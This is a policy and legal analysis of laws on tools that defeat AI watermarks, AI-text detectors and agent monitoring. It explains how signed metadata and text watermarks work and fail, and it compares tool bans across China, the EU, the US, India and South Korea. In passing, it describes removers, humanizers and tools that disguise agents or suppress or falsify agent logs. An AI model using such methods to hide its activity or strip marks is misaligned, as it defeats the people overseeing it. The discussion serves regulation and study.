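# Regulating Tools Built to Evade AI Watermarks, Detectors and Monitoring

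## What are AI evasion tools, and what do they defeat?

An AI evasion tool is a product, program or service used mainly to defeat systems that mark, detect or monitor the use of artificial intelligence. Some of these tools strip the signals that developers put into AI-generated pictures and text. Others rewrite AI-generated prose until detection software classifies it as human. A third group hides the activity of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, from the people responsible for overseeing them. Many of these tools also have legitimate uses.

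More laws are requiring AI output to be marked, which gives evasion tools more to defeat. Indicator, a publication that audits how online platforms label AI content, counts California, India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places with labelling rules in force or on the way. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The code itself (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary. It turns the legal duty into detailed commitments, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission.

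### Labels and signed metadata

The simplest mark is a visible label, which is meant to inform viewers directly and needs no software to read. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a transparent logo on every clip, but services that strip the logo soon appeared, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. EU rules require whoever uses an AI system to make a deepfake to label it, and require the system's provider to add machine-readable marks.

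Signed metadata is a record of origin stored in a file with the picture or sound. Fritz (2026) describes the procedure in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the Commission. The generating software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the content. It stores the hash with the time and a note such as "generated by AI", and the provider signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that neither the note nor the content has changed since the provider signed it. The main standard, C2PA, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

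Forging such a record is practically infeasible as long as the keys stay secret, but losing one is easy. The record is stored beside the pixels, so any operation that copies only the pixels, such as taking a screenshot, leaves it behind. OpenAI says that uploading an image, resizing it or changing its file format can also remove the record. Many platforms strip metadata on purpose, to protect privacy or save space. Fritz notes that a C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture it describes. Even where a record survives, the next platform may not read it. Indicator's March 2026 audit, as summarised by IPTC, a standards body for news media, found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A missing record is therefore poor evidence that anybody removed it, which will matter to any law that punishes removal.

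Plain text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for both signed metadata and a watermark on pictures, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, but they accept a watermark alone for text outside a file.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a mark embedded in the content itself. In text, it is a statistical pattern in word choice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that is easy to follow by hand.

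A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random using those probabilities. To add the watermark, software feeds the previous token into a random number generator whose settings only the key holder knows. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the software slightly raises the scores of those tokens before the model picks. This makes a green word more likely to be chosen when several words would work equally well, but the increase is too small to change the result when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The list changes with each new token, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout the text.

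To check a passage, someone with the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts. In one of the paper's examples the passage is 36 tokens long and each list holds a quarter of the vocabulary. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would hit a green token about 9 times. The passage contained 28. In general, if *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the length of the passage and *γ* the green share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

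*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

Here the numerator is 28 − 9 = 19 and the denominator is about 2.6, so the count is more than seven standard deviations above what chance would produce. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. They suggest flagging a text when *z* exceeds 4, which would wrongly flag roughly 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

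The watermarks now in wide use work a little differently. Google has marked text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text, a method introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), and Anthropic has adapted it for its Claude models. The method uses a key to replace the random choice between possible next words, without changing how likely each word is to be chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number would determine the choice, but with the watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine it, so the result can be "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next.

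Dathathri and colleagues use a knockout tournament to choose each token. In their small illustration, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, with repeats allowed. The key and the recent text determine each candidate's score, 0 or 1, for each of three rounds. Candidates are paired in each round, the higher score advances, and the final winner becomes the next token. Averaged over the random scores, each token keeps the probability the model gave it, so quality does not suffer; a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses supported this. The checker averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and watermarked text has a higher average than expected by chance.

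Both schemes need enough text and enough freedom to choose between words. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt texts shorter than 200 tokens. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" there is only one right next word, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Computer code also leaves little freedom in word choice.

Editing can also weaken a watermark. Anthropic says that light editing of Claude's text will probably leave some of the watermark and that a complete rewrite will remove it. Image detection can fail after a gentler, ordinary edit such as cropping, with no evasion tool involved. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026), a Reuters analysis, found that Meta's new detection tool missed some cropped pictures from Meta's own generator. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos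 generated by its own Muse Image AI* (Sarwar, 2026) puts the share missed at more than half.

Even a mark that survives indicates only that a particular model probably handled the text at some point, which is less than people tend to assume. If a person writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the whole English version carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that proofreading can also be enough to trigger detection, though Anthropic expects a handful of corrections to be too few in many cases. Some people who want a mark removed therefore wrote the work themselves.

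The developer adds the watermark, holds the key and decides who may check for it. Anthropic offers anyone a free checker for signed files but limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and selected businesses, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Watermark removers are built to defeat this system. Bergmann (2026) reported in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that removers were spreading quickly on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

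### Detectors without a key

An AI-text detector estimates from style alone whether a machine wrote a passage. Companies such as Pangram sell these detectors, and teachers and editors use them on work whose origin they doubt. A detector needs no cooperation from the model's developer, so people can run it on text from any model, watermarked or not.

Detecting AI text by its style is less certain than checking for a watermark. With a watermark, the checker can calculate how often human text will be wrongly flagged, because the lists are random and a human writer doesn't know them. Stylistic signs don't allow that calculation, because people can write the same way. Anthropic mentions two habits of AI prose that detectors can pick up, overusing the word "quietly" and denying one thing in order to assert another, but both also appear in human writing. The vendor therefore has to measure the error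 rate on sample texts, and the measured rate holds only for writing that resembles the samples. Dathathri and colleagues warn that detectors do badly on unfamiliar material, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others, and depend on differences between human and machine prose that may shrink as models improve. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider detection without marks mature enough to satisfy the EU's legal standard, and left it optional.

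A humanizer is a service that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human. Its customers include students who pass off AI-generated work as their own, but also people who wrote every word themselves and fear being falsely accused of using AI. It's hard to call the second group evaders in any ordinary sense.

### Watching what agents do

Agent monitoring covers what an AI agent does, whereas watermarks and detectors apply to finished content. An agent may browse websites, run code, send messages or spend money, and several parties have reason to watch it. The model's developer checks incoming requests for signs of fraud or hacking. A business that uses agents keeps logs so it can reconstruct what happened when something breaks, and it may have a second model review each action. Websites try to tell agents from human visitors so they can limit or block the agents.

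Tools for evading monitoring also vary. Some disguise an agent as a human visitor, some conceal which customer is behind a request, and some suppress or falsify logs. What counts as evasion is less clear for monitoring than for watermarks. If a company runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, the developer can't observe how it is used, but the company hasn't defeated any monitoring system because none was in place.

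### The tool, the act and the person

A program that deletes metadata from photographs can help a fraudster pass off a generated picture as news, or help a reporter keep a source's location out of a published image. The deletion is the same in both cases, but the uses differ in the person's purpose and in whether anyone is deceived.

A use ban forbids a harmful act, such as deception or destroying evidence, whatever tool the person used. It would apply to a fraudster who used an evasion tool, but not to a reporter who used the same tool harmlessly. A tool ban forbids making, selling, advertising or possessing the tool, whether or not anyone has done harm with it. The argument for a tool ban is that it is easier to enforce, because the harmful acts are many and mostly private, while sellers are fewer and have to advertise. The argument against it is that it also restricts people who have hurt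 nobody, and most of these programs are dual-use, with both lawful and unlawful uses.

The EU code contains limited rules on both the act of evasion and the tools for it. Signatories' terms of use must prohibit intentionally removing or tampering with metadata, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. Signatories also promise not to market or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" machine-readable marks. The rule on tools is broader, since it also covers watermarks and has no written exception for research. Both rules depend on the signatories, and Bontcheva and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance.

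### Judging a ban by older bans

Whether a tool ban is worth having depends on three things. The first is enforceability, meaning whether the authorities can find the people who break the law and prove a case at a cost they are willing to bear. The second is the chilling effect, meaning the lawful activity that people give up for fear of breaking the law. This is the hardest to measure because the evidence is largely research that was never published and products that were never built. The third is adaptation, meaning how evaders respond to the ban. A ban can be easy to enforce and still fail on this measure if every seller closes and the customers download the same tool for free.

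Bans on AI evasion tools are too new to have much of a record on any of these. Older bans have one, though none is a perfect match.

Radar detectors and signal jammers are a fair comparison to AI evasion tools because people buy them to thwart somebody else's instrument. But they are hardware, so customs officers can seize them, and a working jammer can be detected by its transmissions. A jammer can also block an emergency call, a physical danger that a missing watermark does not pose.

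Tools that break digital locks, the technical barriers against copying films, games and software, resemble AI evasion tools more closely in form. They are also code, they spread by copying, and security researchers need them. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the tools defeat. A digital lock blocks access on behalf of an owner who has money at stake and a reason to sue, while a watermark blocks no one and mostly serves strangers who may never learn that it was there.

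AI evasion tools can resemble tools that hide evidence from someone entitled to see it, such as software that wipes files ahead of an investigation. The comparison works fairly well for agent monitoring, since an agent's logs may be the evidence, but poorly for everyday AI text, because most readers have no legal right to know how a paragraph was written.

An emissions defeat device, often just software, makes a vehicle pass a pollution test it would otherwise fail, much as a humanizer makes AI text pass a detector. However, an inspector who distrusts the laboratory result can measure the car's exhaust on the road, while a disputed essay has nothing comparable to measure. The harm also differs, because exhaust damages lungs directly, whereas unmarked AI text does harm mainly when it misleads someone. Selling a watermark remover or humanizer is therefore at least one step further from any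 injury than selling a defeat device, and the seller may not know whether the buyer will mislead anyone.

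## Which laws already forbid removing AI marks or supplying the means?

Most laws on AI marks regulate the companies that apply them and leave people who later remove the marks to other areas of law. China's rules also cover people who remove labels and people who supply the tools for doing so.

### China

China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The Measures require explicit labels that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture. They also require implicit labels in the file's header, which record that the content is AI-generated, which service made it and a reference number. They encourage watermarks but do not require them.

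Under Article 10 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), labels must not be "maliciously deleted, altered, fabricated, or concealed" by any organisation or individual, and "tools and services must not be provided for others" to do those things. The quotations are from the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The article also forbids harming people through improper labelling, which would presumably cover putting an AI label on someone's genuine photograph.

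China bans both removing AI marks and supplying tools to remove them. The ban on supplying tools applies whether or not the supplier charges, so it covers a hobbyist who posts a remover online as much as a company that sells one. It doesn't mention possessing a tool or writing one for personal use.

The Measures never define "maliciously", although the word limits both the use ban and the tool ban, which covers only tools supplied for malicious conduct. A seller could argue that customers only wanted a cleaner picture. The Measures list no exceptions for research, privacy or security testing, so a researcher who publishes a removal program can only argue that it was not supplied for malicious conduct.

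The older Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, cover AI-generated and AI-edited media. Article 18, as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), bars everyone from using technical measures to delete, alter or conceal the required labels. It applies even without malice, but it does not ban removal tools. According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the newer Measures implement the Provisions and do not replace them. Someone who removes a label for a harmless reason may therefore comply with Article 10 and still break Article 18.

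Article 9 of the Measures gives users a lawful way to avoid the visible label, which is to ask the AI service for output without one. The service may agree if its user agreement spells out the user's own labelling duties, and it must keep logs for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file. An artist who dislikes a logo across a picture therefore has an alternative to a removal tool, but may have to pay for it. The Oxford China Policy Lab found that Dreamina, an image and video generator, reserved unwatermarked output for paying customers.

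Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it. Platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels. They must put a visible notice beside content if it has an implicit label, if the user declares that they used AI, or if the platform itself finds signs of AI generation. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials. That check would miss an app that only strips metadata, because it doesn't generate content.

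The Measures set no penalties, as the law firm summary HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* confirms. Article 13 requires the regulators for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting to deal with violations under other laws. Some of those laws clearly apply to AI companies. In April 2026 the internet regulator penalised three apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label content, citing the Cybersecurity Law and rules on generative AI and labelling, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law had raised its fines and extended its reach abroad from 1 January, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

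The penalty an independent toolmaker would face is less clear. The penalty clause in the Deep Synthesis Provisions names AI service providers and the firms that give them technical support. For everyone else, it relies on general public-security and criminal law. The Cybersecurity Law punishes people who supply programs made for breaking into networks or stealing data, but a program that deletes a label from the user's own file does neither.

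Some toolmakers may themselves be AI service providers, in which case they would fall under the penalty clause and have to label their tools' output. The Provisions' definition of deep synthesis includes "text style conversion", which describes a humanizer fairly well. It also includes the enhancement or restoration of images, which arguably covers a remover that uses AI to repaint the area under a logo.

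A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, written by the Ministry of Public Security, would give the authorities a clearer penalty. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 text. Article 14 would forbid making, selling, supplying or using several kinds of equipment and software, such as tools that change a caller's number. Provincial or national police authorities, together with other regulators, could add other tools that are specially used for online offences or that can evade regulatory systems. A label remover could qualify on the second ground, whatever its maker intended.

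The draft provides for confiscation and a fine of one to ten times the illegal gains. If the gains are below 50,000 yuan, or there are none, the fine could reach 500,000 yuan, so people who give a tool away could still be fined. Serious cases could bring up to 15 days' detention. Article 15 would allow people to supply certain dual-use tools, including software that fakes a device's location and software that can break into computers, if they registered the tools with the authorities and recorded the real identity of each buyer and user.

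### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but Article 50 does not forbid anyone else to remove the marks. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. Their marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The Act addresses removal mainly through the robustness requirement, which obliges providers to make marks reasonably hard to remove, whether by ordinary editing or deliberate attack.

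Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems in their work, have a separate duty. They must label deepfakes and disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A company that strips the mark from a deepfake and publishes the picture as genuine breaks this rule only because it failed to disclose. It would comply if it removed the mark but added a clear caption.

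The deployer's duties do not cover purely personal use or merely passing on other people's content. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's guidelines, explains that those who only disseminate AI content are not deployers if they have no authority over the AI system. The guidelines encourage them to preserve marks. A social network therefore does not breach Article 50 by stripping metadata from every upload.

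The marking duty has covered both old and new systems since 2 December, when the grace period for older ones ended. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, introduced that grace period, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Watermark detection does not have to work across different systems until 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*, a briefing by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

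The Code of Practice from June 2026 goes further than the Act on removal, but only for companies that sign it. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory's AI system must keep recognisable metadata marks already present in files that people upload, such as pictures, where technically feasible. The company may change or replace metadata in good faith when later processing requires it, for example to keep the information accurate, or for purposes such as security audits and research.

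Signatories' terms of use or documentation must forbid tampering with metadata, with the same exceptions. The Code does not require the terms to forbid removing a watermark, even though a watermark is the only mark it expects on text copied out of a chat window. Developers of free and open-source systems need only mention in the documentation that leaving metadata intact is good practice, because the Code does not interfere with the freedoms that an open-source licence grants.

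Measure 1.2 also contains the Code's clause on circumvention tools. Most obviously, the clause stops an AI company from selling a remover alongside its own generator. It might also require a signatory that runs an app store to refuse other people's removers, since "make available on the market" could cover listing them. But the commitments apply to signatories as AI providers, and the same measure only *encourages* those that also run platforms to preserve metadata.

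Breaking the Code carries no separate fine. A signatory that ignored Measure 1.2 would lose an easy way to demonstrate compliance, and a regulator could examine whether it had also breached Article 50.

### The independent remover in EU law

Within weeks of the August start date, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a program that Meyer says removes the watermark from text written with Claude. Meyer objected that the watermark can flag writing that is largely a person's own. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the internet law scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) concluded that Meyer had not broken the AI Act, because the marking obligations apply to providers and Meyer was a third party who made neither an AI system nor a large model.

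That reasoning is sound for a program that merely deletes or disturbs a mark, but less secure for a tool that is itself generative. Many humanizers use a language model to rewrite the customer's text, and on a plain reading Article 50(2) then requires the operator to mark the new version. The operator's best defense is the exception for systems that merely assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A humanizer aims to keep the meaning while changing nearly all the words, so the result would depend on whether a regulator treated wholesale rewording as a substantial alteration. If the duty did apply, selling a humanizer would remain legal, but its output would have to carry a mark, so customers would have much less reason to buy it.

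Edwards also asked whether the quick defeat of Anthropic's watermark put the company in breach, and the answer was again no. The Act requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Under the Code, signatories should also plan for realistic attacks and are encouraged to update their threat assessments often. A remover on the market may therefore push a provider to improve its watermark, but the remover's existence does not put the provider in breach.

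Contract law might apply to Meyer where the Act does not. Anthropic's consumer terms have no clause specifically about watermark removal, but Edwards found a ban on "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" that could be read to include it. Anthropic could suspend the account of someone who broke that ban, or sue them for breach of contract.

This is a fairly weak threat. The clause is in a sentence about disrupting Anthropic's services, alongside examples such as malware and flooding a service with traffic. A court might well decide that editing a finished text on one's own computer doesn't disrupt those services. Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them, and a toolmaker may never have opened an account, although Edwards thinks Meyer probably had. A banned user can usually sign up again under another name. Meyer would be easier to sue than most because he is publicly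 identified, but Edwards doubts that Anthropic would want the bad publicity.

Other laws could still apply to how people use such a tool. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat using a remover as strong evidence against someone already suspected of deception or infringement. Edwards also raises the UK's offence of supplying hacking tools, but thinks the required intent would be hard to prove.

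### The United States

California's AI Transparency Act is the most developed American law on AI marks. It took effect on 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, postponed it and added duties for platforms. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible.

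The California Act's disclosure duties cover only images, video and audio, so it requires no mark in text for a humanizer to remove. Edwards describes the Act as if it did require marks in text, which is an understandable mistake because its definition of a generative AI system mentions text.

The provider must also require licensees, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This is the closest the original Act comes to an anti-evasion rule, but it protects only the system's ability to add marks and doesn't cover someone who removes the mark from a finished picture.

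Two further duties start on 1 January 2027. Large online platforms, those with more than two million monthly users, may not knowingly strip provenance data that meets recognised technical standards, to the extent technically feasible. Sites that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required disclosures. The second duty could affect a site hosting an image model with its marking function switched off. It would not normally affect a site hosting a small program that deletes metadata, because that is not a generative AI system.

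The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can bring a case. None of these provisions targets independent toolmakers, and Edwards also notes that the Act has no criminal provisions for individual developers such as Meyer. Utah and Washington have since passed their own laws. Washington's began as House Bill 1170, which closely followed the Californian model when it was introduced.

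Federal law has no general rule against removing AI marks, though copyright law forbids removing certain copyright information. The most relevant recent bill in Congress is the COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would forbid knowingly removing, altering, tampering with or disabling provenance information "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" affecting commerce.

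The bill would generally ban removing provenance information only when the purpose is deceptive, which is a narrower test than China's "maliciously". A reporter who deleted metadata to protect a source would not violate it, nor would a novelist who removed a watermark from an edited chapter, unless the novelist was also deceiving buyers. Large platforms could not remove provenance information even without a deceptive purpose, except for limited research into their own security. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and some content owners could sue. The bill does not ban supplying removal tools, so a prosecutor would have to find another way to connect the toolmaker to a customer's deception.

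The AI Labeling Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2023, would rely on contracts instead. AI developers would have to make their disclosures difficult to remove where feasible, and take reasonable steps to prevent others from using their systems without those disclosures. Those steps would include contract terms forbidding users and licensees to remove the disclosures. Such terms would not bind a toolmaker who has no contract, the same weakness Edwards identified in Anthropic's terms.

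### India and South Korea

India's rule on the means of removal is aimed at online services. Amendments to its information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that let people create synthetic media to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another identifier. The services may not enable users to modify, suppress or remove these marks. An image generator with a "remove label" button would break the rule. A separate program running on the user's own computer probably would not, since the rule applies to intermediaries. A service that fails to comply risks losing its legal protection against liability for what its users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine.

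South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell people when generative AI produced something. It allows fines of up to 30 million won, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year. The Act's transparency article does not ban removing AI marks or the tools for removing them. In December 2025 the government announced plans for another law that would require people who post AI-generated pictures and videos to label them, and would forbid platform users from removing or tampering with the labels.

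### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction and who is bound | Act forbidden | Tool forbidden | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Labelling Measures, Article 10: everyone | Maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing labels | Supplying tools or services for those acts | None listed; malice required. Article 9 allows output without a visible label | None of its own; other laws apply |
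| China, Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 18: everyone | Deleting, altering or concealing labels by technical means | None | None listed | Other laws; the penalty clause names AI providers and technical supporters |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50: providers and deployers | Failing to mark output or to disclose deepfakes and some published text; no ban on removal as such | None | Standard editing; no substantial change to input; personal use by deployers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
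| EU, Code of Practice, Measure 1.2: signatories | Removing metadata from files their systems process; terms must also forbid users to tamper with it | Supplying or promoting tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks | Good-faith processing, security audits and research, for the metadata rules only; open-source developers need only advise users | None of its own; Article 50 fines if the Act is also breached |
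| California, AI Transparency Act: large providers and their licensees; platforms and hosting sites from 2027 | Disabling a licensed system's marking function; from 2027, knowing removal of provenance data by large platforms | From 2027, hosting AI systems that do not add disclosures; no ban on separate removers | Text; limits of technical feasibility | $5,000 per violation per day for providers, platforms and hosting sites; court orders and legal costs for licensees |
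| US, COPIED Act (bill): everyone, with stricter rules for large platforms | Knowing removal in furtherance of unfair or deceptive conduct; most removal by large platforms | None | Platform security research | Federal and state enforcement; lawsuits by some content owners |
| India, information technology rules: online services | Failing to label synthetic media | Enabling users to remove marks within the service | Routine good-faith editing | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' posts |
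| South Korea, AI Basic Act: AI businesses | Failing to disclose generative AI; no ban on removal | None | Grace period of at least a year for fines | Up to 30 million won |

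## How can a law tell an evasion tool from an ordinary one?

China's rule on removal tools depends on the word "maliciously" and the EU code's on "purpose", but neither text defines its term. Older laws on other evasion tools had the same problem, because the forbidden product often works much like a permitted one. Legislatures have tried to separate the two by what the tool does, what it is for, what its seller knew, or what its holder seemed about to do with it.

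### What the tool does

A signal jammer transmits radio noise that stops nearby phones, satellite navigation or police radar from working. US law bans jammers based on their technical effect, regardless of purpose. Under the Communications Act (GovInfo), nobody may "manufacture, import, sell, offer for sale, or ship" a device that breaks the federal rules on radio interference. According to the FCC (2020), which regulates radio, there is no exemption for homes, vehicles, businesses or classrooms, so a teacher who jams phones during an exam breaks the same rule as a burglar who jams an alarm.

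The same provision forbids using such a device, again whatever the purpose. State of mind does matter under a separate section of the Act, quoted in a 2012 FCC order, which forbids people to "willfully or maliciously" interfere with authorised radio communications.

Congress went further with radio scanners in 1992. It told the FCC to refuse approval to any model that could receive mobile-phone frequencies, or that a user could readily alter to do so, even if the owner only wanted to listen to aircraft radio.

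An effect test is easy to apply, since lab tests can settle most disputes. But it works well only if ordinary products don't have the forbidden effect, and plenty of ordinary software removes AI marks as a side effect.

### What the tool is for

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans tools for breaking digital locks, looks at purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* sets out three tests, and a tool that meets any one of them is illegal:

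- It is "primarily designed or produced" to get around a lock.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
- The supplier markets it, or knowingly has a partner market it, for getting around a lock.

The marketing test can make an innocent product illegal without any change to its code.

Section 1201 doesn't currently cover watermark removers because an AI watermark doesn't restrict access to a work or copying of it, but a legislature could borrow the section's wording for a law on AI marks.

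A tool's purpose can differ from its author's motive. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a ruling reproduced by the Copyright Alliance, the defendants said programmers had written DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, so that people could play the discs on Linux computers. The court found that DeCSS "was designed primarily to circumvent CSS", the encryption on the discs, and that the reason for writing it didn't matter. This reasoning is a problem for researchers, who usually can't test an attack without designing it to work.

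Section 1201 exempts some encryption research and security testing. Encryption researchers may build a tool and share it with collaborators or with someone checking their work, but the exemption doesn't mention public release. Security testers may also distribute tools, but only if the owner or operator of the computer system has authorised the testing. Neither exemption would suit watermark research very well, because a researcher can attack a watermark without entering anyone's system and may need to publish the code so that strangers can check the result.

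Section 2512 of the federal criminal code, which bans covert listening devices, covers anyone who makes, sells or possesses a device "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications (GovInfo). The maximum sentence is five years.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, Congress meant the ban to cover microphones disguised as cuff links, staplers or martini olives, which have few uses except eavesdropping. It did not mean to ban the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although these can also pick up private conversations. A jury can apply the "primarily useful" test by examining the device, without determining what its maker intended.

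Section 2512 also bans advertising the use of *any* device for secret interception. The Department of Justice says the ban covers ordinary devices, even when the recording would be lawful because one person in the conversation had agreed to it. A shop could sell a normal voice recorder but not advertise it for secretly recording conversations.

### Effect and knowledge together

The Clean Air Act's rule on defeat devices combines a test of the part's effect with a test of the person's knowledge. As quoted by the EPA, the US environmental regulator, the rule bans making, selling or installing a vehicle part if "a principal effect" is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" an emission control and the person "knows or should know" that the part is for that use.

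The word "a" matters because a part can have several principal effects. A part that adds horsepower by disabling a pollution filter can be illegal even if buyers want only the horsepower. The words "should know" prevent sellers from escaping liability by not asking what their customers are doing.

### What the seller or holder expects

Britain's law on hacking tools depends mostly on what the supplier intends or believes. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act forbids making or supplying any article, including a program, with the intention that someone use it for hacking or a related computer crime. It also forbids supplying one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. Edwards says the offence requires intent, but belief is enough under the second rule, so a seller who thinks a tool is likely to be used for hacking could be guilty even without wanting that to happen.

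Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, is a closer precedent for section 3A than Article 11 of the UN Cybercrime Convention. Edwards traces the section to Article 11, but Parliament passed it in 2006, 18 years before the UN adopted that treaty. Both treaties are narrower than the British law. They cover programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, and only if the supplier also intends such a crime. They also exclude tools for the authorised testing or protection of computer systems.

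Section 3A has no written exception for testing, so British researchers have to rely on prosecutors' judgement. Edwards notes that, under official guidance, prosecutors consider whether a case would be in the public interest, which is meant to protect security researchers. Edwards thinks the public interest in prosecuting the developer of a watermark remover would probably depend on whether the developer made money from it.

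Section 3A probably wouldn't apply to most watermark removers, because editing one's own file isn't hacking. Any test based on a user's crime works only if what the user does is a crime. Few laws outside China forbid removing an AI mark in itself, so a legislature that wanted to copy section 3A would need to ban removal first.

A newer British offence, in section 149 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, depends on the circumstances in which someone has a device. It applies to anyone who possesses, makes or supplies an electronic device "in circumstances which give rise to a reasonable suspicion" that someone will use it in vehicle theft. The section doesn't describe the device any further, so having a device that is lawful in a repair shop could be an offence in a car park at 3 a.m. The maximum sentence is five years.

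The accused has a defence if they did not intend or suspect such a use. They only need enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the minister gave the example of someone showing that they run a company supplying legitimate electronic devices. The minister also justified letting courts assume a criminal purpose by saying that the devices have few legitimate uses. That argument would be weak for paraphrasing software, which has many legitimate uses.

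The same Act is stricter about SIM farms, devices that use five or more SIM cards to make calls or send messages. Anyone who has one must prove a good reason or lawful authority. Ministers could extend this rule to other articles, including software, that they consider made or adapted for online fraud. That might include a watermark remover. In July 2026 the law firm DWF listed the measures on vehicle-theft devices and SIM farms among those not yet in force.

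### How much vagueness courts accept

Sellers often object that a purpose test doesn't tell them in advance which products are illegal. The US Supreme Court considered this objection in two cases about drug paraphernalia, which can include pipes and scales that also have lawful uses.

In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that sold records and smoking accessories, argued that the phrase was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It read "designed" as referring to features the manufacturer had given the item, regardless of how the customer meant to use it, and thought a shop could hardly market something for drug use without intending to. But the Court allows more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, and it decided only that the rule was clear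 enough in at least some cases.

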